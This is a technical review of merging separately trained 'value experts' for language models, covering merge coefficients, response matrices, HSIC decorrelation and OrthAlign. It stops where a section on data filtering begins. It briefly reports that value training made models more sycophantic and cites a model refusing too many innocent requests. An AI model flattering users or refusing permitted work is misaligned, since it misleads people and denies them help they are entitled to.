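# Independent control of separate values in merged language models

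## How a merged model gets one control per value

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further on examples of better and worse responses to instil qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which researchers call "values". People want different mixes of these values. A hospital and a crime novelist, for example, would probably set harmlessness at different levels. Training a new model for every mix costs too much, so some researchers train one version of the model per value and then merge the versions by arithmetic on their weights. The merge multiplies each version's contribution by a separate number, which a user can raise or lower. Control is independent if changing one number changes only the corresponding value.

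### From preference data to a merged model

All the versions start from the same *base model*. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights each.

Each value then needs a preference dataset, in which each entry holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Some collections already separate the values, such as Anthropic's roughly 160,000 dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. Others have to be sorted by value. Kim and Lee began with UltraFeedback, which rates responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each pair to the value on which the preferred response outscored the rejected one by the most. If it scored three points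 higher on honesty and one point higher on helpfulness, the pair went into the honesty set. After cutting the sets to equal size, they had 5,457 pairs per value.

On each dataset the researchers train a *value expert*, which is either a full copy of the base model or a small add-on for it. The usual training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs no separate model to score responses. For every pair it asks how much likelier the preferred response has become since the base model, asks the same about the rejected response, and pushes the gap between the two upwards. The quantity that training reduces is

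−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the expert and the base model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how tightly training holds the expert to the base.

The small add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves the base weights frozen. For each weight matrix it covers, training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is the change to that weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Kim and Lee used rank 16, and Xu and colleagues used rank 64. The product is an ordinary weight change, so the rest of the procedure works the same way for adapters and full copies.

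Subtracting the base model's weights from the expert's weights gives the *value vector*. The idea goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), in which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues computed such differences for ordinary tasks, added several of them, and multiplied the whole sum by one scaling number that they picked on validation data. A single number can only make everything stronger or weaker together. Separate control needs a number for each vector, and Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, wrote the merge in that form:

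θ(c) = θ₀ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Here θ₀ stands for the base weights, v₁ to vₙ for the value vectors, and c₁ to cₙ for the *merge coefficients*, which serve as the controls. Setting all the coefficients to zero gives the base model, and setting c₁ to one and the rest to zero gives the first expert. Any other setting gives a new model without further training.

Jang and colleagues merged experts for tasks like summarisation and translation. By default, they gave each of N experts a coefficient of 1/N, though in some cases unequal coefficients that added up to more than one worked best. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a theoretical analysis of such merges, uses the same formula, and Xu and colleagues adopted it for values. Some versions require the coefficients to sum to one, so raising one coefficient means lowering another, even if the vectors have nothing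 in common.

### Three meanings of independence

"Independent" can refer to the weights, to the model's internal activity or to its behaviour, and papers on merging slide between these.

In weight space, two value vectors are independent when they are perpendicular. The standard measure is their *cosine*, which is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The measure is probably popular partly because anyone with the weight files can compute it without running the model.

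Independence can also be defined for internal representations, one level above the weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Two controls are independent at this level if the changes they make to the activations do not overlap. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that adding two task vectors to a model's weights produces internal features close to the sum of the features from two models with one task vector each. This does not show that the controls are independent, because two changes can add together and still point in the same direction.

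Behavioural independence means that raising one coefficient changes only the behaviour it controls. It is the only one of the three kinds of independence that users want, because they see the model's answers and not its weights or activations. If a user asks for more honesty and the answers also become more long-winded, it doesn't help that the two vectors are perpendicular.

The user also cannot infer behaviour from the other levels with much confidence. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They represented each value in several ways and tested whether values with similar representations also had similar training effects. The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while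 comparing the values' written descriptions reached 0.05. Overlap inside the model therefore predicts the effects of training much better than the written descriptions do, but it leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

### The response matrix

A *response matrix* is a table of how each control affects each behaviour, with a row for each behaviour and a column for each control. The entry in row i and column j is the change in behaviour i when coefficient j rises by one unit. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the rest are *off-target effects*, which papers also call interference, leakage or spillover. Control is independent when every off-diagonal entry is zero.

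For small changes near the base model, the entries can be calculated from gradients. If gᵢ is the gradient of behaviour i, the direction in weight space in which that behaviour improves fastest, then a small weight change Δ moves the behaviour by about gᵢ · Δ. One unit of coefficient j changes the weights by vⱼ, so the entry is gᵢ · vⱼ. Xu and colleagues use the same linear approximation in their theoretical argument. Because the formula uses the gradient of one behaviour and the value vector of the other, rather than the inner product of the two value vectors, a cosine of zero between the value vectors doesn't establish that the entry is zero unless the directions of the gradients are also known.

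Take two values, honesty and helpfulness, with value vectors of length one and a cosine of 0.6. Suppose also that each behaviour improves along its own value vector, at a rate of one unit of behaviour per unit of distance, so that g₁ = v₁ and g₂ = v₂. The response matrix is then:

| | Honesty coefficient up by 1 | Helpfulness coefficient up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in honesty | 1 | 0.6 |
| Change in helpfulness | 0.6 | 1 |

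Raising the honesty coefficient by 0.5 moves the weights by half of v₁. This increases honesty by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and helpfulness by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so helpfulness moves 60 per cent as far as honesty even though its own coefficient hasn't changed. In this special case, the response matrix equals the *Gram matrix*, the table of inner products between the value vectors, and inverting it would in theory cancel the overlap.

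A cosine of 0.6 is plausible. On Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and Lee measured +0.61 between helpfulness and honesty, +0.39 between helpfulness and instruction-following, and an average of +0.51 over all six pairs of values. But they measured cosines between gradients at the base model, estimated from 128 pairs per value in the attention layers only. Trained value vectors result from several hundred training steps, and the cosines between them could be higher or lower.

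The example makes some strong assumptions. Real value vectors have different lengths, so one unit of one coefficient can have a much larger effect than one unit of another. Real behaviours are also measured on different scales. The assumption that gᵢ equals vᵢ is even stronger because it forces the matrix to be symmetric, so honesty must affect helpfulness exactly as much as helpfulness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues found that measured effects are nearly symmetric. A symmetrised copy of their matrices correlated with the originals at 0.89, where perfect symmetry would give 1.

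Kim and Lee also bound the error of the linear prediction for their training losses. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L, and the merged weights lie within a distance R of the base, the prediction for one value is off by at most LR²/2, so doubling the distance quadruples the possible error. They present this as a local result and concede that real losses only roughly satisfy its conditions. One of their own tests gives reason for caution. They designed a merging rule partly around these gradients, and before any further training the merged model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another model judges the answers, was 0.3 per cent, compared with 29.8 for the base model and 31.2 for a plain average of the same four experts. The experts were therefore fine, and the problem was how the rule combined them.

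### What measured responses look like

Liu and colleagues have the largest measured table of this kind. They trained a separate model on each of 49 values, using 4,000 preference pairs per value, and scored every model on all 66 values in situations where two values conflict. A positive entry is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative entry is the share of the original score that training removed. For DPO on Qwen-3-8B, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33. The average absolute effect on other values was 0.18, more than half as large, and the worst entry was −0.79. The rows are the trained values, so the table is the transpose of the one above. Each model is a single expert at full strength, not a merge, so the table does not measure the effect of changing two controls together.

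The evidence for merged models is thinner. Kim and Lee merged four experts with coefficients of 0.25 each, then raised one coefficient to 0.4 and lowered the other three to 0.2. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, the equal mix scored 45.0. Favouring the truthfulness expert raised the score to 47.6, favouring the honesty expert raised it to 47.1, and favouring the helpfulness expert lowered it to 40.0. On a separate honesty test, favouring the honesty expert lowered the score from 67.2 to 65.6, but retraining with a different random seed shifts that score by about 3 points, so the drop is too small to be meaningful. These figures also mix several columns of the response matrix, because the other coefficients fell whenever one rose.

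A response matrix may need more rows than columns. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on subsets of preference data that express particular values. Training on one value brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Every value they tried also made the models more validating and sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with the user. A matrix with rows only for the values that have their own experts would leave out sycophancy, which no one intends as a control.

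### Spillover and conflict

Off-target effects can be positive or negative. In the worked example, honesty and helpfulness rise together. If the cosine were −0.6 instead, raising the honesty coefficient by 0.5 would lower helpfulness by 0.3. Xu and colleagues found negative effects on the Anthropic dialogues, where the expert trained for helpfulness became less harmless and the expert trained for harmlessness became much less helpful.

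Positive and negative entries are both failures of independence, because in both cases a control changes a behaviour it should have left alone. Only a negative entry is a conflict, where raising one value lowers another. A positive entry is useful as long as everybody wants more of every value, but it also means that lowering one value lowers the other. Suppose a model refuses too many innocent requests and its operator lowers the harmlessness coefficient by 0.5. If the entry between harmlessness and honesty is +0.6, honesty falls by 0.3, even though the operator only wanted fewer refusals.

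Papers often blur the two. Xu and colleagues measure interference as the inner product of two values' loss gradients and describe a large result as destructive. But a large positive inner product means that a small step that improves one value also improves the other, so two values that help each other are counted as interfering badly. Kim and Lee are more careful. The cosines between their four values' gradients are positive for all six pairs, and they point out that some direction therefore improves all four values at once, at least for small steps. They also report that the four gradients do not all have the same sign at about 71 per cent of the weights they examined, which is less than the 87.5 per cent expected if each sign were random.

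Researchers disagree about what to do with the off-diagonal entries. Some think the merge coefficients already give enough control, since a user can try many settings and keep the model with the best trade-off, whatever each coefficient does alone. Others see correlation between the experts as a defect and want to remove it during training or in the merge. Another proposal is to split the value vectors into a part that all the experts share and parts specific to each value, and handle the shared part separately. Some argue that related values should move together, so full independence would be the wrong goal.

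## The view that merge coefficients already give enough control

On this view, developers can leave the correlation between experts alone because they can try many settings of the merge coefficients and keep the best model. This works only if averaged experts still function as language models and the merged models cover the trade-offs that people want.

### Why averaging does not break the model

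Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a network that works badly. The units in a hidden layer can be in any order without changing what the network computes. Separate training runs produce different orders, so averaging mixes units that do unrelated jobs. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that experts from one base model avoid this problem because they inherit its order and further training changes their weights only slightly.

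The resulting property is *linear mode connectivity*. Two trained models θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly connected if the loss, the error that training reduces, never rises more than a small tolerance above that of the worse model anywhere on the straight line between them, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ for α between 0 and 1. Song and Zheng also bound the loss at the midpoint, which exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²/8, where L is again the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes. Experts that stay close together therefore merge with little added loss. Linear mode connectivity rules out a collapse in quality, but it does not determine which behaviours change along the line.

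### Rewarded Soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, extended the idea from one loss to several rewards, where a reward is a score that a separate model or formula gives to an output. Their condition is that, for every reward Rₖ and any non-negative coefficients λᵢ that sum to one,

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ)

Suppose one expert model scores 10 for completeness and 4 for factuality, and another scores 2 and 8. Under Rame and colleagues' hypothesis, averaging the two models' weights equally produces a model that scores at least 6 on both. They could prove the hypothesis only approximately and for simplified rewards, so they treated it as something to test.

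They also proposed that the merged models form a *Pareto front*, the set of models that none of the others beats on one reward without losing on another. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, because better data or a better algorithm could always push it outwards. So they compared merging with a more compute-intensive method, which uses the same training procedure to train a new model on (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂ for each weighting μ.

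The language experiments used LLaMA-7B with low-rank adapters and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model on scores for its own outputs. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. Rame and colleagues trained one expert on each reward and varied the merge coefficient from 0 to 1. The merged models scored above the straight line between the experts, and their front had roughly the same shape as the one produced by training a separate model for every weighting. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for separate training, and on Reddit posts it scored 1.176 against 1.186. Merging was thus about 8 per cent worse on news and 1 per cent better on Reddit, and it needed only two training runs.

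An experiment on image captions comes closest to testing the coefficient as a control. It used two standard measures of overlap with human captions: BLEU1, which rewards precision, and ROUGE, which rewards recall. Apart from noise, each score moved steadily in one direction as the coefficient changed, so a user could predict which way each would go. But changing the coefficient moved both scores, and training on BLEU1 alone lowered ROUGE somewhat.

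In image generation, training on a reward model of visual taste named "ava" also raised the score from a second one, "cafe", but the cafe expert did poorly on ava. A merge that gave the cafe expert 10 or 20 per cent of the weight still beat the ava expert alone on both scores. This is good evidence for the view, because a simple search over coefficients finds that improvement without anyone separating the two rewards. The paper's test with four reward models for a conversational assistant is less relevant. All four judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so they hardly count as four values.

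### Personalized Soups

A few months later, Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Personalized Soups*, 2023) applied the method to preferences that directly conflict. They started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and chose three pairs of opposed preferences, which were answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. GPT-4 compared responses to 10,000 prompts on one preference at a time, and they used those judgements to train one expert model per preference with PPO. Simulated users each picked one side of every pair, which gives eight possible combinations. For each combination, the researchers merged the three matching experts.

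The main alternative was a single model that Jang and colleagues trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written into the prompt. On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 favoured the merged models in 53.0 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, while human judges favoured the single model in 56.2 per cent. Quality is therefore about even, and the stronger argument for merging is that it needs less training when preferences are added. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations doubled to 16. They had to retrain the single model on all of them, while merging needed only two new experts. GPT-4 then favoured the merged models in 59.1 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner.

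GPT-4 also compared the models' answers for general helpfulness, which had no expert of its own. It rated the merged models about as helpful as the original Tulu-7B, though ordinary training on general preferences did better. This is reassuring for the view, since the personalised training had not visibly damaged overall helpfulness.

The experiments, however, swap whole experts in and out and never vary one coefficient while holding the others fixed. The paper's scores for single preferences don't isolate a coefficient's effect either, because each is an average over every combination that includes the preference. In the paper's sample answers about whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the sassy expert produced an answer with a "Duh!" in it when merged with the schoolchild and concise experts, but a long paragraph of botany, neither sassy nor concise, when merged with the PhD and concise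 experts. One sample proves little, but an expert's effect may depend on which other experts it is merged with, and a response matrix for small changes near the base model would not capture that.

### What a Pareto front can and cannot show

A good Pareto front shows that some merged models make good trade-offs, but not that one control can change a behaviour without affecting the others. If two models lie on the front and one is more factual, it must be worse on some other reward, or the other model would not be on the front. Any coefficient that moves a model along the front therefore changes at least two behaviours.

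The front also doesn't depend on how the controls are defined. Suppose one developer offers the controls c₁ and c₂, and another offers d₁ = c₁ + c₂ and d₂ = c₁ − c₂. Users can reach the same models with either pair, so the fronts are identical. The response matrices differ, because raising d₁ by one unit with d₂ fixed raises both c₁ and c₂ by half a unit. Defenders of plain averaging can fairly say that this difference doesn't matter to a user who only picks a finished model, but it does matter to a user who already has a model and wants to change one thing about it.

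A Pareto front also shows only what is plotted on its axes. A plot of completeness against factuality would not show the sycophancy that Arora and colleagues found.

### When the coefficients must sum to one

Both soup papers require the coefficients to sum to one. This keeps every merged model between the experts, where linear mode connectivity applies, but it also ties the controls together. Take the honesty and helpfulness vectors from the earlier example, which have length one and a cosine of 0.6, with each behaviour improving along its own vector. With coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), both behaviours stand at 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 above the base model. Moving to (0.7, 0.3) gives:

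honesty = 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88

helpfulness = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.72

When the honesty coefficient rises by 0.2, the helpfulness coefficient has to fall by 0.2. Together, these changes raise honesty by 0.08 and lower helpfulness by 0.08. If the honesty coefficient had risen on its own, honesty would have risen by 0.2 and helpfulness by 0.12. The two values therefore help each other, but the user sees a conflict because the extra honesty makes up for only 0.12 of the 0.2 in helpfulness lost to the lower coefficient.

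For a cosine of ρ, shifting δ from one coefficient to the other changes the two behaviours by +δ(1 − ρ) and −δ(1 − ρ). Switching completely from one expert to the other (δ = 1) therefore changes each behaviour by 1 − ρ.

| Cosine | Change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) | Full range of each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +0.32 and −0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0 | +0.20 and −0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | +0.08 and −0.08 | 0.4 |
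| 0.9 | +0.02 and −0.02 | 0.1 |

Merge coefficients give the least control when averaging the experts is safest. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between the experts is 2(1 − ρ), so the damage at the midpoint is at most L(1 − ρ)/4. The range of control also shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, so two nearly identical experts merge with almost no damage but leave the user almost nothing to adjust.

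An easy way to loosen the constraint is to add the base model as another ingredient. Its value vector is zero, so the honesty coefficient can grow by taking weight from the base model. Going from 0.4 honesty, 0.4 helpfulness and 0.2 base to 0.6, 0.4 and 0 raises honesty by 0.2 and helpfulness by 0.12. This removes the artificial conflict, but raising honesty still spills over into helpfulness. Xu and colleagues drop the sum-to-one rule altogether.

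### Better experts, or a second control

A user who cares equally about two values would naturally set both coefficients to 0.5, but that may not be the best setting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show why with a toy model that has only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1), where each reward peaks. The best model for this user is at (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6, while the equal merge is at (2, 0) and scores −3.5. The second reward falls off four times as fast in y, so the best compromise is halfway between the experts in x but much closer to the second expert in y. A single coefficient moves the merge the same fraction of the way in x and y, so it can't reach that point. Searching over coefficients still recovers most of the loss. The best point on the line between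 the experts scores about −2.86, with coefficients of about 0.29 for the first expert and 0.71 for the second.

Xie and colleagues change the experts instead. They train each one on a mixture of the rewards, with a share β for its main reward and the rest split equally among the others. In the toy example, with mixtures of 0.6 and 0.4, the equal merge is at about (2, −0.58) and scores −2.60, which is almost perfect. Xie and colleagues compute the merge coefficients by inverting the table of reward shares, and they report better results than earlier merging methods.

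This makes the experts more alike, however, and Xie and colleagues warn that a β that is too small reduces control. With β at 0.6, for example, a user who wants a 0.7 to 0.3 mix needs coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, well outside the span between the experts. Xie and colleagues also measure control by the total reward, weighted by the user's preferences. This is a weak measure of independent control because off-target effects can cancel out. For a user with equal preferences, a model that scores 6 and 6 ties with one that scores 2 and 10.

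The same group's next paper, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), argues that the path from a model's weights to its output is too long and complex for precise control. The method still uses a merged model but no longer relies on its coefficients alone. It adds a second control, which adjusts the probabilities of the next word while the model writes. This control is itself a merge of what the paper calls "value models", which predict reward and have no particular connection to human values. The paper reports that these predictors are also linearly connected, and that the two stages together outperform existing methods.

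### Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial model with 111 billion weights, describes a much larger test. Cohere trained six experts, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. Only the safety expert resembles a value expert, and the others are for skills. Cohere merged the experts by weighted average at two stages of training, and staff chose the coefficients by hand.

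Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were, in Cohere's words, "much less predictable". Some of these losses must come from the rule that coefficients sum to one, so the finding doesn't show how much was true spillover. Either way, users get roughly the improvement they intended, with side effects that are hard to foresee.

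Cohere saw no significant gain from more elaborate merging methods. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) likewise found that plain averaging gives results comparable to more advanced methods when the base model is large and strong, although merged models often perform worse than the individual experts. These findings are probably the best practical argument for the view, since the simple method works at commercial scale and more complicated ones have done little better.

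The weakness of this view is that finding the right coefficients may take many tests. Merging takes little computing power, but Cohere tracked 500 metrics and describes evaluation as the bottleneck. In steps of 0.1, two coefficients that sum to one have 11 possible settings, four have 286 and six have 3,003. If six controls were independent, a developer could tune each one separately and would need only 66 tests, 11 for each control. Searching can make up for the lack of independent controls when there are two or three values, but it becomes a poor substitute as the number grows. Cohere's developers raised the coefficients of weak domains and then tested small changes around the best merge so far, rather than trying every combination.

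A developer who picks merge coefficients by average score could also lose one value without noticing. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026), which merges image models, reports that merged models lose much of the expert's ability on some tasks even when average accuracy stays high. Its method therefore tracks the worst-preserved fifth of the tasks separately and uses validation results to set the weights.

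Cohere also used methods other than merge coefficients. The developers left out one expert at a time to find "collisions", cases where one expert damaged the others. Even small differences in formatting between experts could cause a collision. To reduce collisions, the developers added a little data from other domains to each expert's training. After the merge, they trained the model again, a step Cohere calls polishing. Polishing had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond both safely and helpfully, the one trade-off in the report that clearly involves values.

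### When the experts overlap

Cohere's experts had distinct tasks, while value experts tend to overlap. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) merged pairs of expert adapters and found that pairs from different domains did better on physics questions than pairs from the same domain. It recommends choosing experts with low correlation, but that advice is hard to follow for someone who wants both honesty and truthfulness.

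Experiments on personality are closer to the case of values. *Personality Vector* (2025) merges experts for psychology's Big Five personality traits, which include openness and extraversion. The cosines between its ten vectors were above 0.3, and merging five traits at once weakened control over them. The paper suggests that overlap between the vectors is a likely cause. DARE, which drops a fraction of each expert's weight changes and scales up the rest, gave the best average correlation with the target traits. But this correlation tests only whether each trait follows its own control, which is the diagonal of the response matrix. A merge could score well even if the extraversion control also made the model more agreeable.

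The broadest evidence on overlapping experts comes from Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, without requiring the versions to have separate roles. They then merged groups of 2 to 12 versions with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the plain addition of weight changes, reliably improved on the individual models, and its gains were limited. The five more sophisticated methods mostly gave no noticeable improvement even over the base model.

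These results give mixed support to the view that coefficients are enough. Simple addition again performed best, but merging experts with overlapping or conflicting aims improved performance far less than the results with distinct experts would suggest. Hitit and colleagues set every coefficient to one, so a search over settings might have found better models. Their benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a merge could score well on them while giving users very little control over its values.

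## The view that correlation between experts should be trained or merged away

If overlapping experts merge badly, a developer can try to remove the overlap before it reaches the merged model. Researchers have tried filtering the preference data, constraining training and changing the merging rule. These methods mostly beat plain averaging on combined scores. The evidence that they give users separate controls is much weaker, and two of the four methods below have no merge coefficients.

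### A penalty on dependence

Multi-Value Alignment (MVA), the method of Xu and colleagues, trains the value vectors one after another. The first is an ordinary DPO expert. Every later vector has to fit its own preference data while staying statistically independent of the vectors before it, so training minimises

DPO loss on value i + α · [ HSIC(vᵢ, v₁) + … + HSIC(vᵢ, vᵢ₋₁) ]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, Xu and colleagues would minimise the mutual information between the vectors, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is hard to estimate for so many weights, so they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in its place.

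HSIC starts from m samples, each with a value for X and a value for Y. A table K records how similar each pair of samples is in X, and a table L does the same for Y. The estimate is

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K H L H) / (m − 1)²

where H subtracts averages from the tables and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is large when samples that resemble each other in X also resemble each other in Y. MVA measures resemblance with a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This picks up relationships that a covariance misses. If X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 while Y takes 1, 0 and 1, the covariance is zero even though X determines Y. HSIC with a kernel of width one is about 0.03.

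A value vector, however, is one long list of numbers, and HSIC needs many paired samples. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to the value vectors without defining the samples. The samples could be single weights or whole rows of a weight matrix, and the choice affects what the penalty removes.

However the vectors are divided into samples, reversing the sign of a whole vector doesn't change the penalty, because a Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between samples, and those stay the same. Two vectors with a cosine of +0.6 therefore get the same penalty as the same pair with one vector reversed, whose cosine is −0.6, so the penalty can't distinguish values that help each other from values that conflict.

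MVA also lets each merge coefficient vary independently from 0 to 1. When coefficients must sum to one, the merged weight change can never be longer than the longest value vector. For two perpendicular vectors of length one, an equal average moves the weights by 0.71, while setting both coefficients to one moves them by 1.41. Xu and colleagues sample many coefficient settings, score each merged model on validation data and keep the models on the Pareto front.

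### What the penalty achieves

Xu and colleagues tested MVA on the Anthropic dialogues and on BeaverTails, a set of 10,000 preference pairs with ratings for helpfulness and safety. Separate reward models scored the answers. On both datasets, MVA had a better Pareto front than plain merging and several joint training methods, and GPT-4 judged its answers better on most values.

An ablation on the Anthropic dialogues switches the two parts of the method on and off:

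| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| No penalty, coefficients sum to one | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| No penalty, free coefficients | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, coefficients sum to one | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Penalty and free coefficients | 1.66 | 0.61 |

With free coefficients, the penalty raises helpfulness from 0.66 to 1.66 and harmlessness from 0.33 to 0.61. Freeing the coefficients adds 0.80 to helpfulness without the penalty but only 0.10 with it. Most of the benefit comes from the penalty, and the penalty and free coefficients seem to be partial substitutes. These results go against Xu and colleagues' conclusion that decorrelation is crucial for free coefficients to work.

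Setting the penalty weight α to 1, 10 or 50 gave almost the same Pareto curves, which Xu and colleagues present as robustness. This is still odd, given how much adding the penalty changes the results. Perhaps even the weakest setting already removes nearly all the dependence it can.

They also replaced HSIC with a penalty that only makes the vectors perpendicular. HSIC generally gave the better front, which they attribute to its sensitivity to non-linear dependence. This explanation is incomplete, because for small weight changes an off-target effect is the inner product gᵢ · vⱼ, which non-linear dependence between two value vectors doesn't affect. HSIC may have worked better for some other reason, such as how strongly each penalty acted.

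### Does less dependence mean less harm?

MVA rests on the claim that dependence between value vectors causes interference. Xu and colleagues measure interference by the inner product of two loss gradients, which is also large when two values help each other. In their appendix, they try to prove the claim more directly by comparing two merges that contain the same vector vᵢ, one with a nearly independent partner vⱼ and one with a more dependent partner vⱼ′.

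The proof splits vᵢ into a useful part and an interference part ε, which lowers the reward by gᵢ · ε. Xu and colleagues then state that the dependent partner makes this loss larger, so gᵢ · ε′ > gᵢ · ε, and conclude that the independent merge is better, but that inequality is what they needed to prove. They also drop vⱼ from the merged model partway through, although the question is how vⱼ affects value i.

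Including vⱼ changes the result because, under the same linear approximation, adding both vectors at full strength raises behaviour i by gᵢ · vᵢ + gᵢ · vⱼ. In the running example of honesty and helpfulness, this total is 1 + ρ, where ρ is the cosine. Each behaviour therefore rises by 1.6 when ρ is 0.6, by 1.0 when ρ is 0 and by 0.4 when ρ is −0.6.

Removing a correlation therefore improves both values if it is negative and worsens both if it is positive. The penalty makes sense for helpfulness and harmlessness in the Anthropic dialogues, where the two experts damaged each other's values. For honesty and helpfulness, it would probably remove a benefit. A user who wants separate controls might accept that loss, but this would justify MVA by the control it gives, whereas Xu and colleagues justify it by performance.

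### Training order

The penalty applies only to later vectors, so the result can depend on which value goes first. Suppose the gradients for honesty and helpfulness have length one and a cosine of 0.6, and ordinary training simply follows the gradient. Honesty goes first, so v₁ = g₁. Helpfulness must then avoid v₁, which leaves v₂ = g₂ − 0.6g₁. The response matrix becomes:

| | Honesty coefficient up by 1 | Helpfulness coefficient up by 1 |
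|---|---|---|
| Change in honesty | 1 | 0 |
| Change in helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The helpfulness control no longer affects honesty, but it has lost 36 per cent of its strength. The honesty control still raises helpfulness by 0.6 because the second training run did not change the first vector. If helpfulness were trained first, the honesty control would be the one that lost strength and stopped affecting the other value. Xu and colleagues also describe a version that penalises all the vectors together, which would avoid this asymmetry, but they train sequentially to save computing power. They do not report testing the effect of training order.

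A related method does have such a test. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on one value after another and restricts each new round of training to directions that matter little for the earlier values. It finds those directions with singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight change into directions and ranks them by how strongly the change acts along each one. If the model was trained for harmlessness first, the strongest directions carry most of what that training changed, and the weakest are candidates for helpfulness training.

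Weak directions may not stay harmless once training strengthens them. Lin and colleagues therefore raise the strength of the weakest k directions to the average of the strong ones and measure how much the harmlessness reward changes. They choose the largest k that keeps at least two-thirds of the original reward. During helpfulness training, they project every update onto those k directions.

OrthAlign protects the value trained first well. Training a Llama-3 model for harmlessness alone gave a harmless-response rate of 90.4 per cent and a helpfulness win rate of 35.9 per cent. Adding helpfulness with OrthAlign raised the win rate to 71.1 per cent, while the harmless rate fell only to 88.1 per cent. In a test with three values, OrthAlign and ordinary DPO were almost level on helpfulness and truthfulness, but the harmless rate was 87.3 per cent with OrthAlign and 52.7 per cent with DPO. Harmlessness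 was trained first, so OrthAlign's main benefit was to stop later training from erasing it.

The training order still affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. When Lin and colleagues trained helpfulness before harmlessness, the harmless rate rose from 88.1 to 92.7 per cent and the helpfulness win rate fell from 71.1 to 61.9 per cent. They call the method robust to order because the average changes by only about two points, but a user who cares about helpfulness would notice the nine-point drop.

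Lin and colleagues' theory gives less protection than it seems to. It assumes that the safety score never curves downwards, so an update perpendicular to the safety gradient cannot reduce safety, and the theorem limits only how much safety can rise. The theorem doesn't cover a model near its best possible safety score, where the score would curve downwards. Lin and colleagues also count any non-zero inner product between gradients as conflict, so their method shares MVA's problem with values that help each other.

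OrthAlign produces one fixed model with no merge coefficients. Its closest equivalent to a control is k, the number of directions open to the second value, and a user has to retrain the model to change it. Raising k from 12 to 26 lowered the harmless rate from 93.8 to 81.3 per cent, while the helpfulness win rate stayed between 63.6 and 65.8 per cent from k = 14 onwards. This makes k a fairly selective control over harmlessness.

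### Filtering the data instead

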